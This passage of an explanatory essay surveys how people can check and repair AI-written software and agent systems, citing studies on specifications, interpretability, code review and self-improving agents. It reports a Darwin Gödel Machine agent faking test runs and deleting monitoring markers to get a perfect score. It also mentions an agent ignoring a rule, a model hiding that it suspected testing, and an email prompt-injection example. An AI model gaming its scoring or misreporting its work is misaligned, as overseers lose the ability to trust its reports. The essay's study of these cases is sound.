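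Lahiri managed to apply the tool to 64 of 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those they had labelled weak scored below it. The exceptions included two more specifications with the wrong label. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it only required the result to be *at least* as large as every difference, so a function that returned a million for a list of small numbers would satisfy it.

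A few specifications failed the soundness check because the tests were wrong. Somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A failed check shows that a specification and a test disagree, and a person still has to decide which is wrong.

The completeness score also depends on the choice of tests. If we add a second test with the arrays [1, 2] and [3, 4], which share no elements, and try the wrong outputs [1], [2], [3], [4] and [1, 3], GPT-4's specification rejects all five. Its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, well into the range of the strong specifications, though the specification is as faulty as before. Lahiri accepts that the wrong outputs need to resemble mistakes that people and AI make. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a specification has no mistakes, though a low score is still a good reason to look for one.

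### Asking about the cases where programs differ

A shopkeeper can't supply enough tests for every rule, but can answer a few questions if they are about the right cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder to find such cases. A model writes several programs and several possible tests from the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

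score = min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*)

Here *P* is the number of programs that pass the test and *F* is the number that fail. Suppose a model writes ten checkout programs, six of which charge £100 for an order of £100 while four charge £90. The test "an order of £100 costs £100" scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test about a £200 order scores 0 because all ten programs charge the same amount. TiCoder therefore shows the shopkeeper the £100 test. If the shopkeeper says the test is right, TiCoder discards the four programs that fail it. Otherwise, it discards the other six. The answer also becomes a permanent test.

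Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, more than half of them from universities. Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty programs, and the researchers had added the correct one. The first assistant showed all five programs. The second showed two tests, asked whether each was right, and removed the programs that were inconsistent with the answers. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked for the outputs.

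Participants chose correctly 40% of the time with the first assistant, 84% with the second, and 64% with the third. The difference between the first and third was not statistically significant.

One question suggests why the second assistant did better. It asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from the list [1, 2, 4, 6]. The second assistant suggested the correct answer, 0, and all the participants who saw it agreed. When the third assistant asked participants to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed with 3 if the second assistant had suggested it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

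The study was small, and the researchers had chosen tests that would remove at least one faulty program. A larger experiment used a correct program instead of people to answer the questions. Within five questions, the share of first-choice programs that were correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. That shows how well the method could work with a user who never makes a mistake.

TiCoder also detects a doubtful case only if the programs disagree about it, and Richter and Papadakis found that the programs often all make the same mistake.

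### Translating the specification back into English

Another approach is to tell the user what the specification says. Amster and colleagues use two models for this. The first sees only the formal specification and restates it in plain English, and the second compares this restatement with the original requirement. The steps are separate because a model that has just read "sort a list" may overlook what is missing from the specification.

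In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The specification was:

`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

The first model wrote that the returned array contains all the elements except the last one. The mistake is much easier to see in the English than in the formula.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, in four formal languages. They made most of the mismatches by changing the meaning of one side of a correct pair. They also rewrote about a thousand of the formal statements without changing their meaning, so that a model couldn't do well just by detecting edits.

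For Dafny specifications of textbook programs, claimcheck missed 5.5% of the faults and wrongly disputed about 8% of the faithful specifications. A single model that saw both texts and had the same advice about harmless rewrites missed 7.7% and wrongly disputed about 14%. For mathematical statements in Lean, claimcheck missed more faults than the single model (11.6% against 4.1%) but wrongly disputed fewer of the faithful statements (about 13% against about 30%). Fewer false alarms are useful because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. But someone who mainly wants to avoid faulty specifications might reasonably prefer the single model for Lean.

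The system caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faults when the first model could see the requirement. But the benefit of using two models may shrink as models improve. When Gemini 3.7 Flash did the comparing, a version of claimcheck scored within a point of a single call given the same advice.

Claimcheck compares a specification with the written requirement, so it can't find anything the requirement leaves out. If the shopkeeper never mentioned vouchers, a specification without vouchers still matches the requirement. But the shopkeeper could also read the restatement directly. Even without being able to read Dafny, they would see the mistake about £100 in "Orders of £100 or more get ten per cent off".

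### Relying on the specification in a larger proof

Trying to use a specification sometimes reveals a mistake in it. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, had agents write tiny programs that used each of 52 algorithms that agents had already written and verified. One of these programs sorts [3, 1, 2] and then proves, from the specification of sorting alone, that the result is [1, 2, 3]. The proof works because the specification requires the result to contain the same items in increasing order. If the specification required only increasing order, the proof would fail, because an empty list would also satisfy it.

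The agents found significant gaps in 8 of the 52 specifications. One of these specifications was for adding an item to a table with a fixed number of slots. It required the table to contain the item if the operation reported success, and to stay unchanged if it reported failure. But it didn't define when the operation was allowed to fail, so a program that always reported failure would have met it. An agent noticed this when it couldn't prove that an item it had just added to an empty table would be there. Another specification, for finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network, allowed results that didn't connect them at all.

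Agents then repaired the specifications, with some criticism from Swamy and Lahiri. The two warn that such small tests can miss gaps in the other 44. An agent might also write a specification that fits only the tests, such as one that covers only lists of three items, though Swamy and Lahiri haven't seen this happen. People still have to review the tests, but "[3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]" is much easier to judge than a general definition of sorting.

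In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala makes the same argument on a larger scale. Most specifications describe internal parts of a system, and he thinks that proving the whole system correct exposes mistakes in them very reliably. Suppose a page in the shop's system must show the ten largest orders, and the program finds them by sorting all the orders. The proof about the page can use only what the sorting specification guarantees. If that specification requires increasing order but doesn't require the output to contain the same orders as the input, the proof fails and exposes the omission, even if nobody has reviewed the specification. If the specification asks for something impossible, the proof about the sorting program fails instead. Any mistake that remains in the specification doesn't affect what has been proved about the page.

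Chlipala gives the example of a programming language, which is hard to specify in isolation because somebody has to define exactly what every feature means. When the language is part of a larger verified system, any mistake in the definition that matters to the application will make the proof fail, so users no longer have to trust the definition.

The argument does not apply to the outermost specification, because no larger proof uses it. If the shopkeeper wanted the page to show the ten best customers but the specification was written for the ten largest orders, all the proofs would still hold. MIT's course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* include wrong specifications among the reasons verified systems still have bugs. A specification may guarantee too little or too much, for instance about whether a repeated request can take effect more than once. Somebody has to decide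 what the shop should do when a customer's phone loses its connection and sends the same order again.

### How much formal text people can review

A person still has to read the outermost specification, and formal text is hard to read even for people with training. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to judge whether rules for a computer-controlled player in a game of capture the flag would keep the player safe and let it complete its task. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. On average, participants were right 45% of the time.

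They also tended to approve what they read, so they judged valid specifications more accurately than invalid ones, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch. Siu and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the common belief that people can readily understand formal specifications.

In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C rated specifications of functions from 14 projects. They rated the AI-written ones about as clear and accurate as the reference versions. But ratings show how good a specification seems to its reader, and GPT-4's specification of common elements had seemed good to experts too. The study by Siu and colleagues is more relevant to control because it measured whether people judged the rules correctly.

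Short specifications can defeat a careful expert. The researcher who reviewed the 300 specifications for *AuXSpec* knew Lean and had the original problems to hand, but missed 2 of the 14 known errors. One was in a line of this form:

`∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`

It looks as if it means that, for every position *i* below *n*, *A* is true exactly when *B* is. Lean groups the symbols differently:

`∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B`

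If *i* is beyond the end of the list, it is not below *n*, so "*i* < *n* implies *A*" is automatically true. The line therefore requires *B* to be true at positions that don't exist, so the specification rejected every possible answer. A reader who knows what the line is supposed to mean will probably read that meaning into it. Nobody noticed the error until an attempted proof failed.

None of these studies measures how many pages of formal text a person can review reliably. Those 300 specifications each covered a single programming problem, while the specification of Djinnlang's translator runs to thousands of lines. Chlipala argues that people can concentrate on the outermost specification and its assumptions about other systems, which would leave them less to read. For a shop, though, that specification contains most of the rules. The shopkeeper would have to judge them through examples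 and English restatements, and depend on another person or another AI to confirm that these match the formal text.

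## Finding and repairing faults in a system nobody wrote by hand

Some mistakes will pass every check and appear only when people use the system. Suppose a customer buys £110 of goods with a £15 voucher, pays £95, and complains. The shopkeeper had never thought about how vouchers and discounts combine, but decides that the right price is £84. To be in control, the shopkeeper must be able to get the price corrected and keep it correct.

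The checkout is an ordinary program, so a programmer can trace the wrong price to particular lines, change them, and add a test for this order. But that repairs only one shop's checkout. The language model that wrote it may produce the same fault in the next shop's checkout, and a model is much harder to correct than a program.

### Why compiler bugs stay fixed

Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, considers this the main flaw in the analogy. Eline accepts that all the major compilers have bugs, but argues that once someone reports a bug, the compiler's developers can reliably find the fault in its source code and repair it. Users can then be fairly sure that the same bug won't return.

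One version of GCC evaluated 1 as greater than 255. To find the fault, a developer can inspect the program after each of the compiler's passes until the wrong answer first appears. Somebody wrote a rule in that pass that is wrong for some numbers. Correcting the rule repairs every program it affected, once people recompile. The developer then adds the example to a regression suite, a collection of tests that developers run on each new version to check that old bugs haven't come back.

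According to Eline, developers can find and repair such faults because a compiler is traditional software. They can trust that a bug won't return because the people around the compiler have standards and keep up the tests. A language model has no rule that a developer could look up. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Eline argues that if a model reads "over £100" as including £100, nobody can find the weights responsible, and even someone who found them couldn't correct them. Eline adds that researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, are trying to change this but hadn't succeeded by February 2026.

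### Repairing the model

Later experiments show that people and models can sometimes correct weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers damaged eight rows of one weight table in a copy of a model with 27 billion weights. They told the model that some of the copy's values were corrupt, but not which ones or how. The model found that the largest weights in one table were far bigger than any elsewhere, and capped them. The copy then solved significantly more problems, although the model had never seen the original values. Smaller models from the same family either made no repair or broke their copies.

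*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) reports effective repairs of deliberately planted faults, though fixed scripts often repaired them about as well as the LLM did. Planted faults are easier to find than learned ones because they have a definite location and may look abnormal, whereas a model that has learned to misread "over £100" may have no damaged weights.

Defects from training are harder to locate. *FORGE* (2026), a method for stopping models from writing abusive text about groups of people, treats them as spread across the weights. The method finds the word in the output that contributes most to the abuse, edits the weights with that word as the target, and undoes the edit if the sentence becomes more toxic. This locates the fault in the text but doesn't identify a faulty rule inside the model. So Eline was too pessimistic about adjusting weights, but still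 seems right that nobody can trace a learned misreading the way developers trace a compiler bug.

Companies can retrain a model without tracing the fault. They can give it many examples of the behaviour they want, or reward that behaviour, as Trinh and colleagues did to make a model ask better questions. Like a compiler fix, this correction can reach every user of the model.

Nobody can work out in advance which requests the retraining will affect. A company can keep a regression suite for its model, but passing a test on "ten per cent off orders over £100" is only weak evidence that the model will handle "a tenth off baskets above £50" correctly. A compiler's regression test also covers only one program, but a developer who has corrected a rule in the compiler understands why that program now works and which others the correction affects. The shopkeeper can't retrain a commercial model and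 has to wait for the company to do it.

Interpretability may eventually provide the missing explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a pair of models. The first turns a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in English, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to contain real information about the numbers. The method helped diagnose unsafe behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But training doesn't directly reward true explanations, so a description may be plausible but wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings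 with independent methods.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that should help safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring already includes tools that translate models' internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's examples are serious incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems, and companies are unlikely to start that kind of investigation over a fault as small as a shop overcharging someone by £11.

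Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a more optimistic view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had concluded that models pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. For example, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames this mostly on ordinary design problems in early image models. With improved designs, 99% to 100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata thinks most neurons in today's largest models are understandable too, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, engineers should be able to find the cause of a misreading much more easily, though they would still have to change that cause without disturbing the model's other readings.

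### Standing instructions

Users who can't change a model's weights can still write instructions for it to read at the start of every job. The shopkeeper's supplier might add "Always ask how discounts and vouchers combine." Like a compiler fix, such an instruction can reach other projects, if they use the same file. Bureš, Plášil and colleagues (2026), in *Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents*, make this a regular part of their method. They correct a mistake about one application in that application's specification, but if agents fail because a general rule is missing, they add the rule to a "skill", a package of instructions that agents use on every project. They found that new work kept revealing missing rules, so they couldn't treat the skill as finished, though they expect the additions to slow down.

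Instructions often work, as with the single sentence that stopped Codex CLI from rewriting good code to match outdated documents, but agents sometimes ignore them. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer who uses coding agents every day reports that one ignored a rule written in capitals and twice uploaded code to the shared copy of a project. The programmer concludes that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". A hook is a small program that runs automatically before an action and can block it.

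One anecdote doesn't show how often agents break rules, but the distinction is useful. A hook can block an upload because software can easily recognise one, but it can't enforce "ask whenever a request is ambiguous" because no program can reliably recognise ambiguity. So the instructions that matter most for avoiding misreadings are the hardest to turn into hooks.

### When the behaviour is a surprise

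A programmer who had written the checkout by hand could explain the £95 from the source code, where the line that subtracts the voucher comes before the line that applies the discount. The rules of the language determine what both lines do, and the programmer almost never needs to read the machine code.

The shopkeeper can't find the cause by rereading the request, because the builder chose which comes first, and only the code records that choice. The shopkeeper can have someone read the code, ask the AI to explain it, or ask for a new program.

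A new program may happen to charge £84, but the shopkeeper won't know why, and the tests of the old program are little evidence that the new one works. Repeated attempts can also fail to produce a working program. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, interviewed 33 students, academics and software developers. Six of them described pasting an error message into an AI tool, getting new code that also failed, and repeating the process without understanding the problem any better.

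Asking for an explanation is usually quicker than reading the code, but the explanation may be wrong, as Claude's theory about the Vendetect crash was. People are also poor at noticing such mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are conditions that should hold when a program reaches a certain point, such as that a checkout price is not negative. They judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both judgments.

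The shopkeeper can do better by using the AI's explanation to predict the price of a new order. Suppose the AI says that the checkout subtracts the voucher before the discount. An order for £130 with the same voucher should then cost (130 − 15) × 0.9 = £103.50. If the discount came first, it would cost 130 × 0.9 − 15 = £102. The shopkeeper can run that order to test the explanation without anyone reading the code.

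### Whether people still read what AI writes

Code review is most companies' main chance to catch mistakes in code. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and someone else checks it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records from January 2024 to April 2026 to follow 802 developers at a software company whose management had told them to double their output with AI. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes and each developer was submitting about twice as many.

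The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. In both periods, humans approved roughly half of all changes without comment.

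This did no obvious harm to the company's code. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss many defects and don't show whether code is gradually becoming harder to maintain. A company can undo a bad change only after someone notices it, which is less likely when fewer people look at the code.

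*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests to open-source projects on GitHub got no review. Much of this reflects which projects received them. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 71% of the AI-written ones got a review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

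In those reviews, about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were orders to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with less than 2% of those on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "thanks", so not all the remaining comments were careful criticism. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they trusted AI-written changes less at first, but they reported checking them in much the same ways as other changes.

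It is also unclear whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

### Whether they understand it

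Reading code helps with repairs only if the reader understands it. Oertel and colleagues tested this with 35 people who knew Java. Each wrote one short piece of code by hand, wrote another with a chatbot's help, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then secretly planted errors in all three pieces and asked the participants to find them.

| Code | Errors found | Average time |
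|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in code they wrote themselves by remembering the original, compared with 34% of the errors in the chatbot's code. They had also finished the programming task about ten minutes faster with the chatbot, so on jobs this small they saved far more time than they lost by using it. But each job was a single function, and some participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described moving on once the tests passed and leaving any problems for later.

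Coding agents leave people even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and with better results, but scored much lower on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. Novices with the agent produced programs as good as the experts' but understood them less well.

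The students answered these questions mostly without seeing their code, so the scores partly measure memory, whereas someone repairing a real program can look at the code. In the last part of the experiment, which is closer to a real repair, all the students had to add a new way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button without the agent. Students who had used the agent earlier started from better programs but did only slightly better, and they did worse than the others once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the better start. Most still preferred the agent. Better models may make repairs by hand less common, but they won't help someone who understands too little to take over when the model fails.

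### Which text to keep and correct

Programmers who use a compiler correct the source code and let the compiler produce new machine code. Someone working with an AI builder can keep and edit the prompt, a fuller specification, or the code, but correcting one doesn't automatically change the others.

A prompt is the easiest to read and change. But each time the AI builds from it, the AI chooses again how to handle everything the prompt leaves out, and in a long conversation the decisions already made may be scattered over dozens of messages.

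Thoughtworks wants companies to keep the code as their authoritative record, because people can inspect it for security holes, licence breaches and malicious additions. The code determines what happens in every case, including the voucher, but it doesn't show which choices were the shopkeeper's and which were the builder's guesses. Bureš and colleagues argue that this makes existing code hard even for agents to work with, because the agents have to reconstruct the intention from code that also contains platform details and accidents of its history.

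One method keeps the specification and derives the code from it. A person and an agent draft the specification together, and other agents write the code and tests once the person approves it. The specification for a small web page on an embedded chip, for example, includes which part must start first, what data the page remembers, and how to test it. Corrections to the application start with the specification. Its developers have tried the method on only one application, which has four parts, and call the evidence preliminary.

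Suppose the shop keeps a specification too, but a programmer in a hurry fixes only the code, by moving the voucher below the discount. Customers now pay £84, but the specification still doesn't specify which comes first. The next rebuild may bring back the £95 price, just as the rebuilt payment service in Treude's example lost its undocumented safeguard. An agent that writes tests from the specification won't test for the repair. If the specification instead requires the voucher to come first, an agent may undo the repair to make the code match.

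A regression test for the £84 order protects the repair as long as nobody deletes the test, but it covers only that order. Adding "the discount comes before the voucher" to the specification covers every order, and later readers can see that the rule was deliberate. The programmer can still patch the code first when customers are waiting, provided somebody updates the specification afterwards.

### If the code becomes unreadable

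Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, expects that people will soon be unable to read AI-written code even if they want to. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), Shavit argues that AI writes tidy code today only because it learned from human programmers. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, then trained against themselves and found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that models trained to optimise code will find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly".

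Programs would then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects". People could test how these objects behave, as physicists test nature, but would learn little from looking inside them. Trusted AI tools would establish that a program was correct and safe. Shavit thinks companies could spend less effort on making code readable, because they could always bring back the AI that wrote it to analyse or change it.

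The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can learn from its results and people can judge it without understanding its moves. The comparison with chess is incomplete because no such rules determine whether a customer should pay £84 or £95. Unreadable code is much less of a problem when it comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. If it has only been tested, people can't read it to find out how it handles the untested cases.

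Bringing back the AI doesn't guarantee a repair either. The company may have withdrawn that model, and a replacement would have to work from the code. If the AI can't find the fault, nobody else can take over. Ewerlöf (2026) makes this point in *Coding is NOT solved* as part of a broader case for reading code: "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." That is too strong, since company directors are responsible for much software they have never read. But they can normally employ people who understand it, and in Shavit's future there might be no such people.

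Ewerlöf thinks people don't have to read the code of personal software, demonstrations, throwaway programs whose results are easy to check, or software for attacking others. For other software, Ewerlöf thinks the effort spent reading should depend on how many people a failure would affect, how far it could spread and how soon someone would notice. A checkout handles other people's money, so by this standard somebody should understand it.

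Companies can also influence whether Shavit's forecast comes true. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code, and they suggest using measures of readability when training agents. Optimised code might then be somewhat slower, but people could still investigate when the AI's explanation is wrong.

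## When the system being built is itself an AI agent

A shopkeeper who wants to know how an AI-written checkout treats vouchers can, as a last resort, pay a programmer to read the code. This may not work if the shopkeeper asks an AI to build something that answers complaints, with the instruction "refund customers fairly". The result is an agent system: one or more AI models together with the prompts, tools and code that let them act on a task. A programmer could read all of its code, perhaps only a few hundred lines, in an afternoon and still not know whether a customer with a broken kettle will get any money back, because the code passes the complaint to a language model whose output determines the refund.

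The shopkeeper's English can now be misread at two points. The builder can misread it when writing the agent's instructions, and the agent's model can misread those instructions whenever a customer writes in.

### Compiling a prompt

Some of the people who build agent systems have borrowed the compiler's vocabulary. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues introduced DSPy in 2023 as a way of "compiling" a declared task into prompts. The programmer states what goes in and what comes out, for example:

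`complaint, order -> refund`

The programmer also supplies some examples and a metric, which is a function that gives each answer a score. In its original form, DSPy then works roughly as follows:

1. Run a first version of the program on the examples.
2. Keep the runs that scored well, including the model's intermediate reasoning.
3. Paste different selections of these runs into the prompt, as worked examples for the model to imitate.
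4. Score each resulting prompt on examples set aside for the purpose, and keep the best.

Programs compiled this way raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 33% to 82%, partly because the better programs also made the model reason in steps. Later versions search for better instructions as well as better examples. In GEPA, a 2025 method, a model reads the records of failed runs and proposes new wording for the instructions.

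What DSPy looks for can be written as a formula. Let Φ be a candidate program, including its prompts, let (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) be the examples, and let *m* be the metric. DSPy tries to find the Φ that maximises

(1/*n*) × (*m*(Φ(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *m*(Φ(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ))

Leroy's condition for a compiler that turns source S into code C was

if S is safe, then for every B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

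DSPy's score is an average over collected examples, while Leroy's condition covers every behaviour of the compiled program. A prompt that fails on one example in a hundred is an excellent result for DSPy, but a compiler that broke programs at that rate would violate Leroy's condition.

An average can also favour the wrong program. Suppose the shopkeeper has 50 old complaints with the right refund for each, and five of them come from customers injured by a faulty product. Prompt A gets all 45 routine cases right and all five injury cases wrong, so it scores 90%. Prompt B gets 40 routine cases and four injury cases right, so it scores 88%. DSPy would keep prompt A. If the shopkeeper makes each injury case count five times as much as a routine one, A's score falls to 64% and B's to 86%. The metric is therefore part of the specification, and a shopkeeper who accepts whatever metric the builder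 suggests lets the builder decide which mistakes matter.

The winning score also overstates how accurate the winning prompt is. Suppose 100 prompts would each be right 80% of the time in the long run, and each is tried on 50 examples. If their errors are independent, the best score will be at least 92% in about 85% of such searches. The winning prompt got lucky, and the shopkeeper will find this out only by trying it on examples not used in the search.

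### Letting a model write the agent

DSPy searches for prompts, while a person decides how the program's parts fit together. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune let a language model make that decision too. They gave the model an archive of known designs, such as one in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. The model wrote a new agent in Python, and the researchers' software scored the agent on example tasks and added it to the archive. The model then used the updated archive to write the next agent. The best agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test and by 14.4 percentage points on mathematics problems in several languages.

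The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would be an improvement. An agent built around a language model cannot produce such proofs, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. An agent reads the records of its failures and changes its own tools or instructions, but not the weights of the underlying model. The modified agent joins an archive if it still works, and agents with higher scores are more likely to be used to produce the next ones.

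After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real programming problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second set the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and compare them.

Replacing proof with testing has a drawback over many generations. If every compiler pass preserves a program's semantics, so does the whole chain, but a rising average score doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps any particular ability. An agent that solves 50% of the problems may fail every problem solved by an ancestor that scored 20%.

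An agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine also got a perfect score without solving the problem it was being scored on. Some agents had claimed to have run tests when they had only written out plausible results, which they then relied on. Zhang and colleagues set the search to reduce these false claims. Their scoring program recognised tool use by special markers in the agent's records, and they told the agents not to change the markers. One agent removed them anyway, so the program found no false claims and gave it the perfect score. The researchers noticed because they had kept every agent's code and could see what each had changed.

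These experiments used models that are now old, and the method has since changed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that an agent uses to decide what to change. *Hyperagents* (2026), by some of the same researchers, includes that procedure in the code the agent may edit, so the agent can also improve how it searches for improvements. Among other changes, the agents added a memory of earlier attempts. The objective is still a score, and the more of the process the agent may rewrite, the more important it is to prevent it from changing the scoring.

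### An agent told to refund customers fairly

Proof still has a place in an agent system, but it applies to the code around the model. Suppose the refund agent can't send money itself and has to ask a small conventional program, which we can call the gate. The gate keeps a running total, *T*, of the refunds it has made today. When the agent asks to refund an amount *r* on an order, the gate pays only if both of these hold:

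- *r* ≤ what the customer paid for the order − what the shop has already refunded on it
- *T* + *r* ≤ £500

The shop therefore never refunds more than £500 in a day, however many requests the agent makes. *T* is zero at midnight. Each payment raises *T* to *T* + *r*, which the second condition keeps at or below £500, and a refusal leaves *T* unchanged.

The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it still holds if the company replaces the model or if a customer's message tricks the agent into trying to refund everyone. The gate plays the same role as the validator in Leroy's construction.

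Permissions work in a similar way. If the agent has no password for the staff records, it can't reveal anyone's salary. The shopkeeper still has to trust the gate, the payment records, and the claim that the agent has no other route to the money. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers and the gate covers only card refunds, the shop can give away £5,000 in vouchers even though the theorem is still true.

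In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes checking an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. The model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted format, and a verifier checks it against the owner's rules. In one of Meijer's examples, a malicious message tells an agent that summarises email to send the summary to an outside address. Because the agent wrote its plan before reading any mail, the message can't add a step. If the extra step comes from somewhere else, such as a misleading description of a tool, the verifier detects that the contents of emails could reach an outside address and rejects the plan.

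Meijer also shows how such a rule can say too little. A user asks an agent to delete the files `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The obvious condition is that neither file exists afterwards:

foo.txt ∉ fileSystem ∧ bar.txt ∉ fileSystem

A plan that deletes every text file satisfies this condition and is shorter than one that deletes the two files separately. The condition needs a second part, which requires all other files to stay as they were. Logicians call this a frame condition. The refund agent's goal needs one too, because "the customer with order 4512 has been repaid" is also true if the agent repays everybody.

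A refund agent can't plan everything in advance, because the right amount depends on the complaint. But its plan can include a step that gets the amount from a language model, just as the email plan gets a summary from one. The verifier then has to show that the rules hold whatever amount the model returns, which is possible for the £500 limit. The judgement about fairness, however, happens inside a step that the proof treats as unpredictable.

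The shopkeeper could try to specify fairness as well. Two customers' £60 kettles might both fail after 13 months, one month outside the shop's guarantee. One customer writes a confident letter about consumer law and the other apologises for troubling anyone. Paying only the first would be unfair. The shopkeeper can rule this out by basing the decision only on the price, the age of the kettle and the type of fault. If a fixed table sets the refund from those three facts, customers with the same facts provably get the same refund.

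A third customer has the same kettle and the same fault, but was in hospital when the guarantee ran out. The shopkeeper would want to give a refund, but the table doesn't allow one because the letter isn't among its inputs. If the agent could read letters, it could make the exception, but it could also be swayed by confidence and good grammar. The shopkeeper could instead add a fourth column for illness and a fifth for bereavement. Each new column makes more of the agent's behaviour provable by leaving less for the agent to decide. By the end the shopkeeper would have written a refund policy by hand, and the proof would show that the agent follows the policy, though not that the policy is fair.

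Limits alone don't make the agent useful either. An agent that refuses every request stays within all of them, just as the verified operating system could print nothing and still satisfy its theorem. The shopkeeper can have the gate automatically refund any unopened item returned within 30 days, because ordinary code can recognise that case. For other requests, the shopkeeper has to review the agent's decisions to judge whether it handles them well. This is workable for a small shop, since the proved limits cap the damage at £500 a day and reviewing 20 decisions a week gives some idea of how the agent acts within them.

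### The case for delegating the design of AI

In a book-length report from January 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made one of the fullest cases for letting AI develop AI. He expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each performing a limited task such as translation or circuit design. One of these services would be developing new services. Many writers on the subject had instead pictured a single agent with its own goals that rewrites itself to become more capable.

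On this view, AI can improve AI very quickly without any system modifying itself. People decide what each new service is for. The service that develops it can use models trained on large amounts of text and video to predict what people would approve of, so nobody has to write down every preference. People also don't need to take part in each step. They can set the direction and monitor the results while the research runs at full speed. Drexler thought, however, that services acting in the outside world needed more caution than basic research.

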